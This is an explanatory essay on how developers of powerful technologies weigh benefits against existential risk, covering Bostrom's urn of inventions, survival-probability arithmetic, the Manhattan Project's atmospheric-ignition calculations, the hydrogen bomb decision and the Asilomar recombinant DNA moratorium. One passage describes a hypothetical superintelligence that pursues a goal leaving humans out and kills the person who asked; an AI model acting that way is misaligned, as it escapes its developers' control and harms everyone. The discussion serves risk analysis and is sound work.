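# How developers of powerful technologies weigh benefits against existential risk

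## What existential risk is and why powerful technologies can carry it

An existential risk is a threat that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. Before the middle of the twentieth century, the only serious ones came from nature, such as the impact of a very large asteroid. Since then people have created others, sometimes knowingly. Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb, and some founders of today's AI companies, thought at least for a time that their work might kill everyone, but they went ahead with it.

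Developers often give two reasons for building a technology that might endanger everyone, that the benefits are enormous and that somebody else would build it anyway. Either reason could be good or bad. Knowing how a technology can endanger everyone helps in judging them, because most technologies, even very destructive ones, cannot.

### Defining existential risk

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he calls a risk existential if a bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or drastically and permanently damage what it could become. He sorts risks by scope, which can be personal, local or global, and by intensity. An outcome is "endurable" if the victims can recover, and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples them for good. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Genocide, for example, is terminal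 but local, and humanity can live through the thinning of the ozone layer, which is global. A risk can be existential even if it is very unlikely.

The reference to potential makes the definition much broader. Bostrom lists four classes of existential disaster, and only the "bang" is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into anything greater. In a "shriek", an advanced civilization arises, but it is a narrow and undesirable version of what was possible. In a "whimper", an advanced civilization gradually loses the things people value.

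The idea that humanity ought to develop into something greater comes from transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. Transhumanists hope for far longer lives and far greater mental powers, and they expect the same few technologies to bring both these benefits and the danger. In their view, caution does harm too, because people keep dying of old age during the delay, and giving up on technology would not be safe either. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom counts a complete and permanent halt to invention as an existential catastrophe in its own right.

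Societies have mostly learned to handle danger by trial and error. After car crashes, chemical leaks and epidemics, people write better rules. That method needs survivors who can apply the lesson, so dealing with an existential risk requires foresight and a willingness to make sacrifices before anyone has seen the disaster. Prevention is also a global public good. Bostrom expects markets to supply too little of it because whoever provides it gets only a small part of the benefit. People deciding in advance also don't know which fears are groundless. Some worried that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but it was a real risk for those who could not yet rule it out.

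### How a technology comes to endanger everyone

Self-replication is the most straightforward mechanism. A conventional bomb does damage in proportion to what someone has built and delivered, whereas a virus makes more of itself. Bostrom compares two projects that each take five semi-skilled people a year, with the same number of malicious people in both cases. If the product is one crude nuclear bomb, the great majority of cities would probably survive the spread of the technique. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions from a single point of release, he expects civilization to last a few years. Researchers can also make a deadly virus by accident, as an Australian team did while trying to develop a contraceptive virus to control mice. Their mousepox strain killed every infected animal, and half of the vaccinated ones. The tiny machines of molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building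 of objects atom by atom, would also copy themselves.

A second route is for destructive power to become easy to obtain. Nuclear weapons have stayed in the hands of nine states largely because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are so hard to make. The energy itself costs little. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that electricity equal to a one-kilotonne explosion would cost on the order of $50,000. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough to release the energy of the atom. Almost nobody would want to destroy a city with them, but among billions of people some would, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for extortion. Hundreds of such people, acting independently, would be enough to ruin civilization.

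Sometimes the danger comes from physics that nobody understands yet. When the United States tested a new hydrogen bomb design in the 1954 Castle Bravo test, its scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons and put the upper limit at 8. The actual yield was 15, because a form of lithium that they had expected to contribute nothing contributed more than the form they were counting on. Physicists have examined similar worries about particle accelerators, for instance that a collision might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical kind of matter that would convert the rest of the planet into more of itself, and calculated that the chance is negligible. As Bostrom points out, a hidden mistake in the calculation is far more likely than the event itself, so the estimate can be trusted only as far as the theory behind it.

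A technology can also make catastrophe more likely without becoming more destructive, by changing people's incentives. During the Cold War, missile submarines gave both superpowers some assurance that they could retaliate after a surprise attack, which removed much of the reason to launch one. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first would have had a large advantage, and each government would have known that the other was making the same calculation. Even ordinary leaders might then have started a war out of fear alone.

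The mechanism people associate with AI is loss of control over a capable system. A superintelligence would be an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Engineers notice and correct bad alignment in a weak system, but they might not get the chance with a system that can outplan them. In Bostrom's 2002 illustration, a superintelligence given a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. This requires only a goal that leaves humans out and enough power to pursue it, not hatred of humans. Bostrom then ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the possible causes of sudden extinction, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and nuclear war second, though he offered the order mainly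 as a basis for discussion.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's 2019 paper describes most of these dangers with one metaphor, in which inventing is like drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot uninvent a technology.

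Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features: states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a forbidden act, no authority can reliably settle the gravest disputes between states, and people's motives vary widely. Some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. "Devastation" means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This is well short of extinction, and Bostrom treats the existential version as a separate, stricter hypothesis. He considers it an open question whether the Vulnerable World Hypothesis is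 true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | "Easy nukes" |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors gain by using a devastating capability | "Safe first strike" |
| Type-2b | Very many actors gain by doing slight damage that adds up | "Worse global warming" |
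| Type-0 | A hidden danger strikes people who sensibly decided to proceed | "Surprising strangelets" |

The table has no separate row for AI, but in a note Bostrom places a race to superintelligence under Type-2a, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. If all the developers cooperated and proceeded carefully but were still wrong, the disaster would be Type-0. An agreement between rivals could prevent a Type-2a disaster but would do little to prevent a Type-0 one.

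Bostrom argues that a general solution would require both extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a camera and microphone around the neck while software monitors for suspicious acts. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He says such powers could serve a tyranny, and he takes no position on whether the world should create them.

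In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom's urn metaphor makes invention look like a lottery. He argues that technologies build on one another in ways engineers can trace, so researchers could map the possible inventions, identify the catastrophic ones in advance and avoid developing them. Bostrom dismisses a general renunciation of technology as unpromising. Ćirković answers that repairing a car also looks unpromising "in its general form", but mechanics do it every day because they know what each part does.

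Bostrom already grants some of this in the 2019 paper. He allows that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and he supports differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. A map would help with that. But some dangers can be discovered only through the same knowledge that makes them usable. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium under a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they understand the chemistry, they can set the whole surface alight with a little oxygen and a strong spark, and they could not have mapped this danger without learning how to cause it. A map also does not restrain anyone who wants to use the dangerous technologies on it. Ćirković presents the idea as an addition to Bostrom's policies, which seems right, because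 the objection weakens the urn as a picture of research but does not refute the hypothesis itself.

### A worked example

The danger of cheap destructive power is easy to underestimate when each individual is very unlikely to use it. Let N be the number of people who can cause a catastrophe and p the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. One person refrains with probability 1 − p. If people act independently, all N refrain with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

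1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a million people each independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that none of them would is (0.999999)^1,000,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is therefore about 63%. It is not 100% because the expected one catastrophe per year is an average, and some years would have two or three while others would have none.

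In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos used this model to estimate how long a civilization lasts. Over y years the exponent becomes N times y, and the median survival time is roughly 0.7 divided by the product of N and p, or about eight months in the example. For a median of a thousand years, the yearly chance for each of the million people would have to be below one in a billion.

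To estimate how many people N might include, Sotos searched a medical database for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015 and found about 1.5 million authors, of whom nearly 180,000 had published five or more. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) puts 180,000 people into the formula, with p at one in a million for each, and gets a median of 3.8 years. If the work also requires so much money and staff that only 2,755 organizations could do it, the median rises to 251 years. These figures are warnings about what would happen if such a weapon existed and all these people could make it, which is not the case now, and nobody has measured p.

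The model also assumes that people act independently, that all of them have the same access and the same yearly chance of acting, and that no defence stops them. Relaxing these assumptions has very different effects:

| Change to the example | Chance in one year | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 8 months |
| Half as many people have access | 39% | 1.4 years |
| All the danger falls in one year out of ten | 10% | 6 to 7 years |
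| Defence stops 999 attempts in 1,000 | 0.1% | about 700 years |

The row about bad years shows what happens without independence. Suppose that nobody would act in a calm year, but in one year out of ten a war or a violent movement raises everyone's chance of acting to ten in a million. The average is still one in a million, but the attempts now cluster in the bad years. Attempts after the first catastrophe add nothing to the count, so survival becomes more likely. Differences between individuals have the opposite effect. If 999,999 people are harmless and one is certain to act, the average is unchanged and catastrophe is certain. Sotos concludes that any spread in p makes survival less likely. That is true of differences between people, but uncertainty about a p that they all share makes survival more likely, as in the example of calm and bad years.

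The assumption of no defence matters most. Restricting access to a thousand people would help just as much as the defence in the table, but knowledge is hard to take back once it has spread, so in the long run safety will probably have to depend mainly on defence. Defending against pathogens is daunting because somebody has to detect the attack, identify the agent, then develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease takes hold. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) expects cures to lag behind new threats while the agent multiplies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that biosecurity currently favours the attacker. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that defence would have to succeed against every kind of weapon of mass destruction, which it considers unlikely.

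*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the more hopeful premise that a dangerous invention can be neutralized if a protection against it arrives at the same time. A commenter objected that discovering a protection is different from deploying it, since an attacker may need to succeed only once, in one place, while the protection may have to work everywhere and all the time. The essay's author replied that the outcome depends on relative cost. A vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents might defeat a virus that costs $5 per infection. Both can be right, with the danger greatest in the years between the discovery of a weapon and the arrival of cheap protection.

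### Three questions that developers often merge

Developers who defend dangerous work often treat three questions as one: how large the risk is, who may accept it on behalf of others, and whether it would make any difference if one developer abstained. A developer who says "the danger is small and others would build it anyway" addresses the first and third questions, but not whether anyone has the right to impose the risk.

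Developers' own estimates of the risk are a skewed sample of the evidence, because those who go ahead tend to be the ones who sincerely believe the risk is low. Bostrom describes a "unilateralist's curse", in which even a very unwise step becomes likely when many well-meaning actors judge separately whether to take it and any one of them can act alone. By the formula from the worked example, if each of 20 laboratories has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous experiment is safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 88%.

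Even a low estimate of the risk would not settle who may accept it. A mountaineer knowingly risks one life, but a one-in-10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, nearly all among people who never agreed to the risk. Much of the profit and prestige, meanwhile, goes to the developer. Bostrom sees a mild form of this problem even in physics, where the people who allocate research money may care more about satisfying curiosity, and less about safety, than the public that pays for the research.

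Bostrom has an answer to developers who say that somebody else will do the work anyway. If one person's work made no difference to when an invention arrives, it would waste time and money, which would itself be a reason to stop. Usually the work makes some difference to the date, and even a month can matter if the technology is dangerous every month until defences are ready. How much one person's withdrawal reduces the risk depends on how many others are at work. If a million people could each cause a catastrophe, one who gives up the ability lowers the yearly chance by less than one in a million. If three developers each run an independent 10% risk of disaster, one withdrawal cuts the total risk from 27% to 19%, provided that nobody replaces the one who withdrew.

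## The atomic bomb: calculating whether a test could end life

The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, were probably the first people to calculate whether their own work might end life on Earth. They assessed the size of the risk well, and their answer has held up. They gave much less thought to who had the right to accept that risk, and nearly all of them kept working after the original reason for taking it no longer applied.

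### Teller's question

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, soon to become director of the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a few theorists in Berkeley to discuss how a bomb might work. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Edward Teller was more interested in fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and wanted to use the heat of a fission bomb to ignite a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. This was the first idea for a hydrogen bomb. But nitrogen nuclei can fuse too, and most of the air is nitrogen, so Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

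Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday at a lake in Michigan. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men decided further experiments were needed to confirm that the air could not burn. Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of recorded memoirs, that Compton counted the danger among the main arguments for setting up a separate laboratory.

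Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who would lead the theorists at Los Alamos, worked on the problem. In a 1991 interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by the journalist John Horgan, Bethe remembered finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he got back from Michigan. Teller later asked Emil Konopinski to do a fuller calculation. Konopinski had also been at the Berkeley meeting, where, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), he suggested tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, as a fuel for Teller's bomb. So the people checking whether a bomb could ignite the air were also helping to design a far bigger one. This was a conflict of interest, although Teller, who most wanted the hydrogen bomb, had also been the one to raise the alarm.

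By the time of the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, on July 16, 1945, most of the physicists treated the danger as a joke. Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe told Horgan that he worried only that the bomb would fail, because he had helped design the part that started the chain reaction. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly wondered whether the joke had come true, because the flash was much bigger and longer than he expected. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it entirely false that the physicists carried out the test unsure whether everyone would die. That is roughly right for Bethe and his colleagues in 1945, though Compton may never have stopped worrying. It does not describe the summer of 1942, when nobody had yet done the calculation.

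### How the calculation works

The fullest account is LA-602, a secret report of August 1946 by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin. They wrote it a year after Trinity, so their wartime reasoning may have differed in detail.

A fire spreads only if the burning part produces heat faster than it loses it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller applied this test to air. They assumed that a bomb had heated some of the air to a given temperature, then compared how fast fusion would release energy with how fast energy would escape as radiation. When they were unsure of a number, they chose the value that made ignition more likely.

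They began with the energy released. Nitrogen is the most common element in air and is easier to break up than oxygen, so the most worrying reaction was between two nitrogen nuclei. This reaction releases at most 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), when it forms magnesium and a helium nucleus. Nobody had measured how often this happens, so the three men assumed that the nuclei react whenever they touch. In one version of the calculation they assumed this at every temperature, and in the other they allowed for the electrical repulsion between nuclei, which makes fusion rare unless the nuclei are moving very fast.

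Then they calculated the energy losses. The products of fusion collide with other nuclei and heat them, and the nuclei pass some of this energy on to the electrons around them. A hot electron gives off X-rays whenever a nucleus deflects it. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy leaves the hot region and doesn't help sustain the reaction.

They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". Above 1, the reaction dies out. They found it to be above 1 at every temperature, but it shrinks quickly as the air gets hotter, falling to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. That corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees, while Bethe's figure for the air around a bomb of that time was about one million. Heating enough air to 100 billion degrees would have taken a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, whereas the plutonium in the Trinity bomb was about the size of a grapefruit.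 They thought even a bomb that large would not have ignited the atmosphere, because of Compton scattering (named after the same Arthur Compton), in which radiation escaping a large enough fireball collides with hot electrons and carries away more of their energy.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less confident on the last page. They could not rule out that the air might burn in "some other less simple mode" that they had not analysed. They added that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactivity. They concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, but called for more work because the argument was complicated and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

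### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number in this story comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. By Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and it was slightly below that. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage.

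There are good reasons to doubt the figure Buck reported from her interview with Compton. Bethe thought that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton. He also told Horgan that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. In *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (Nautilus, 2023), the science writer Philip Ball wonders how much of the interview really took place, because many of the quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

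LA-602 is also evidence against the figure, because it calculates a ratio between two rates of energy flow, not a probability. Compton may well have told somebody what risk he would tolerate, but no known calculation produced a probability just under his limit. A number like three in a million could only have been a guess at the chance that the physics was wrong.

If Compton did use this threshold, though, he was willing to accept a three-in-a-million chance of killing the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, which amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. The war killed that many people about every six hours on average, so by this calculation the risk would have been worth taking if the bomb shortened the war by a day. But the calculation leaves out everyone born since, and Compton doesn't seem to have thought this way. He told Buck that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the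 Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, which puts extinction in a different class from even the worst defeat.

No one outside the project had a say either. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no evidence that the physicists ever took the question to civilian officials. Hitler did hear of a similar danger. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler was not pleased at the thought of ruling a "glowing star". In 1946, before a series of naval bomb tests, the American Nobel laureate in physics Percy Bridgman objected to the whole form of the argument. He wrote that to an outsider the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak.

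### When the calculation may be wrong

Bridgman's unease has a precise form. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they are really giving the probability that it happens if their argument is sound. The argument might not be sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

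P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

The first term is the calculated risk, multiplied by the chance that the argument is right. The second is the chance that the argument is wrong, multiplied by the chance of disaster in that case. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, one in 1,000 such arguments has a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster if this one is flawed is still only one in 1,000. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times larger than the risk in the report, so almost all the danger comes from the possibility of a mistake.

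The same arithmetic gives the following results for other starting points. The probabilities in the two middle columns are illustrations and not measurements.

| Calculated risk | Chance the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 3 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4 in a million |
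| 3 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 13 in a million |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |

A calculated risk "slightly below" Compton's limit would therefore have been above it once he allowed for error. The last row shows that the correction makes little difference when the estimate is already high, such as the several per cent or more that some AI developers have given for the risk of catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)* likewise notes that the claimed odds of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

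Ord and colleagues support the figure of one in 1,000 for careful arguments with a statistical study of retractions. It estimated that journals would withdraw between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. An example closer to the bomb is the flawed safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth. The collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed that this argument did not account for the fact that nobody would be around to observe a planet that such a collision had destroyed. The corrected estimate was still reassuring.

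The Castle Bravo test, which had an unexpectedly large yield, is the best evidence that bomb designers make this kind of mistake. Its fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. Ord and colleagues, who separate errors of theory, model and calculation, class this as an error of model. The designers understood nuclear physics well enough but overlooked how one form of lithium would react, even though Los Alamos had some of the best physicists in the world and they knew how much was at stake. The overlooked reaction is uncomfortably similar to the "less simple mode" of burning that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had admitted they could not exclude.

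When a risk estimate is middling, a hidden flaw in the calculation may be just as likely to mean the true risk is lower as that it is higher, but when the estimate is almost zero, the true risk can't be much lower. A more serious objection is that if every calculation might be wrong, nobody could safely drop a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it and not dropping it seem equally dangerous, and the two tiny risks cancel. The atomic bomb was different because there was a specific mechanism to worry about.

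### Why physicists were confident anyway

The formula does not show how likely a disaster is if the argument fails. The physicists can reasonably reply that what matters is how large an error it would take to turn a safe result into a dangerous one. The designers of Castle Bravo were wrong by a factor of 2.5. Bethe (1946) considered a bomb heating water to 20 million degrees, about as hot as he took the centre of the sun to be and far hotter than a bomb could make it. He calculated that even then the most favourable reactions would fall short of replacing the lost energy by a factor of at least 10^26, so an error the size of Castle Bravo's would not make the result dangerous.

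He also denied that the result depended on extrapolating beyond what experiments had tested. The particles involved have less energy than those that physicists routinely used in laboratories, and experiments had confirmed the theory of how light nuclei react at low energies. The main thing that could make the calculation badly wrong was a resonance, an energy at which nuclei react much more readily than usual, but Bethe found that even the strongest possible resonance left the reaction far too weak. Finally, he pointed to the stars, which contain the elements found in air and water at higher temperatures than a bomb could give its surroundings, yet burn for billions of years without exploding. He called this evidence supplementary because astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars were themselves theoretical.

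In terms of the formula, the comparison with stars matters because it is partly independent of the calculation. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. Real arguments are never quite independent, and these two share some nuclear physics. But the comparison with stars also provides evidence about reactions that nobody has thought of, which no calculation can do by itself.

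Later work removed most of the remaining doubt. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the nitrogen reaction with an accelerator built partly for this purpose and found it weaker than LA-602 had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told the young experimenters why their results mattered. After Dudley's article, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) described a new computer calculation at the Livermore weapons laboratory, which Batzel directed. The calculation assumed a 375-megaton explosion and nitrogen five times as reactive as in LA-602, yet the burning air added less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy before going out. A 1979 study found that igniting the oceans would require about 20 times as much deuterium as they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

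Bethe's "simply impossible" is therefore a fair description of what physicists knew by 1976, but he had been more careful earlier. Time reported that soon after the war he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and in 1946 he wrote that any improved bomb would need a new analysis before it was tested. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when their conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. The physicists at Trinity had a sound argument with enormous safety margins, but they had not yet measured the reaction it concerned. The second term of the formula may have been large enough to matter in 1942, but not later.

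### The German bomb

The benefit that justified all this was getting the bomb before Hitler did. German chemists had discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938, and many of the physicists in the American project were refugees who knew how good their former colleagues were. Bethe, who had left Germany when the Nazis came to power, began looking for war work as soon as France fell in 1940. If Germany was likely to get the bomb, even a real risk of disaster at Trinity might have been worth taking.

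The fear that Germany would build a bomb first was reasonable, but it turned out to be wrong. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, compares the five countries that worked on a bomb during the war. Germany had a secret project by the spring of 1939, before most of the others. However, only the United States made the vast industrial commitment that a bomb required, and the evidence suggests that the Germans never thought of the kind of uranium bomb that would work. They had largely given up on building one by 1942, the year Oppenheimer went to see Compton, but the Americans didn't learn this for another two years.

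Late in 1944, Allied investigators following the armies into Europe captured papers showing how little progress Germany had made toward a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, had joined only because he thought an Allied bomb was the only way to deter a German one. When he learned that Germany would not have a bomb, he asked to leave and was gone by the end of the year. He is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

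Rotblat wrote in 1985 that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and thought the debate about using it could come afterwards. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. Saving lives in that war was a serious argument and might have justified continuing. But the project had begun out of fear that the bomb would come too late to stop Hitler, and there is little sign that its leaders reconsidered it when the purpose became shortening a war the Allies were already winning. By 1945, as Ord notes, they were working to have bombs ready before the war ended.

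In November 1945 Oppenheimer told the scientists at Los Alamos that they had done the job because it was "an organic necessity", and that "if you are a scientist you cannot stop such a thing." If a benefit could disappear without changing anyone's plans, it was probably not their only reason for continuing. The computer scientist Bill Joy later took the project's momentum as a warning when he called on researchers to give up some technologies.

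### The hydrogen bomb

Four years later, Oppenheimer and several other leaders of the wartime project did try to prevent an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Teller and his allies had called for the effort after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In October the government sought advice from its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired and which included Conant, Fermi and Isidor Rabi. All eight members present opposed the effort.

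The committee had technical doubts about the hydrogen bomb, since nobody knew how to make it work, but objected mainly to what it would do. Unlike a fission bomb, it has no practical size limit. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never build one. Fermi and Rabi called its existence "a danger to humanity as a whole" and proposed asking other countries to promise not to develop it either. They thought the United States could tell whether a country had broken the promise, because it could detect a test. By 1949 nobody on the committee was worried about igniting the atmosphere. The committee did agree with Teller's statement in his 1945 letter to Fermi that the danger of the hydrogen bomb lay in human behaviour.

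President Truman overruled them on January 31, 1950, according to Hewlett and Duncan's official history, *Atomic Shield*. He reportedly asked his advisers whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and when they said yes, he replied that there was no choice. His decision assumed that the United States needed to match every weapon its enemy had. The committee's majority had already argued that it did not, because the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with even if the Soviet Union got hydrogen bombs.

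The evidence suggests that the Soviet Union would not have matched American restraint, which supports Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken an American pause for a trick or a sign of weakness. Soviet work had begun before Truman's announcement. Fermi and Rabi's proposal for a mutual promise might have worked better than a one-sided halt because it would have given each side a way to check on the other, but Truman never put it to the Soviet government.

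The technical doubts lasted only until 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work. The United States tested it the next year and destroyed a Pacific island. Oppenheimer had dropped his opposition by then, although the moral objection applied to the new design as much as to the old one. At the 1954 hearing that led to the loss of his security clearance, he explained that the programme of 1949 had been "a tortured thing", while the new one was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that."

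## Biologists who stopped their own experiments: recombinant DNA, flu and mirror life

Biologists have stopped work in their own fields at least three times since Oppenheimer told his colleagues in 1945 that scientists cannot stop a thing like the atomic bomb. In 1974 they put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and in 2012 they paused research that made bird flu more contagious. In 2024 a group that included people who had hoped to build "mirror" bacteria asked the world not to build them.

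Only the mirror-life researchers thought they might be facing an existential risk. In 1974, biologists worried mainly that recombinant DNA research could cause new infections and cancer. A flu pandemic could kill many millions but would almost certainly leave survivors. The three decisions are still worth comparing because each time, many of the people who best understood the danger also wanted to do the work.

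### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1973 they could put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. The bacterium they usually used, *Escherichia coli*, also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. If a laboratory strain with a dangerous gene escaped, nobody could predict how far the gene would spread. Scientists at a conference that year asked the US National Academy of Sciences to investigate the danger.

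The academy's committee, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, answered in July 1974 with a letter in the journal *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Its members included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique and were therefore holding up their own research.

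Many scientists protested the moratorium. Everyone still observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which describes it as the first in the history of science.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by the organizers Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and defined four levels. Minimal-risk work required only ordinary hygiene, such as wearing a lab coat and not eating at the bench. Low-risk work also required limited access and a ban on sucking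 liquids into pipettes by mouth. Moderate-risk laboratories needed lower air pressure than their surroundings, so that air would leak in and not out. High-risk laboratories needed air locks, showers for everyone leaving and treatment of the exhaust air.

The organizers relied even more on biological barriers: using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, they expected, would make the work safer by "many orders of magnitude". They still deferred a few experiments that seemed too dangerous even with existing safeguards, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Because estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first", they wanted to start with strict rules and revise them as evidence came in.

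The revisions mostly loosened the rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued its first guidelines in June 1976, began relaxing them in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Tests had shown that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives poorly in the gut, and none of the feared epidemics happened. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards but drops unnecessary requirements for low-risk work.

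So the scientists of 1974 had overestimated the danger, but that doesn't mean they were wrong to stop. Most of the postponed work could resume after about seven months. Strict rules could also be loosened later, but nobody could have recalled an organism once it had spread through the human population.

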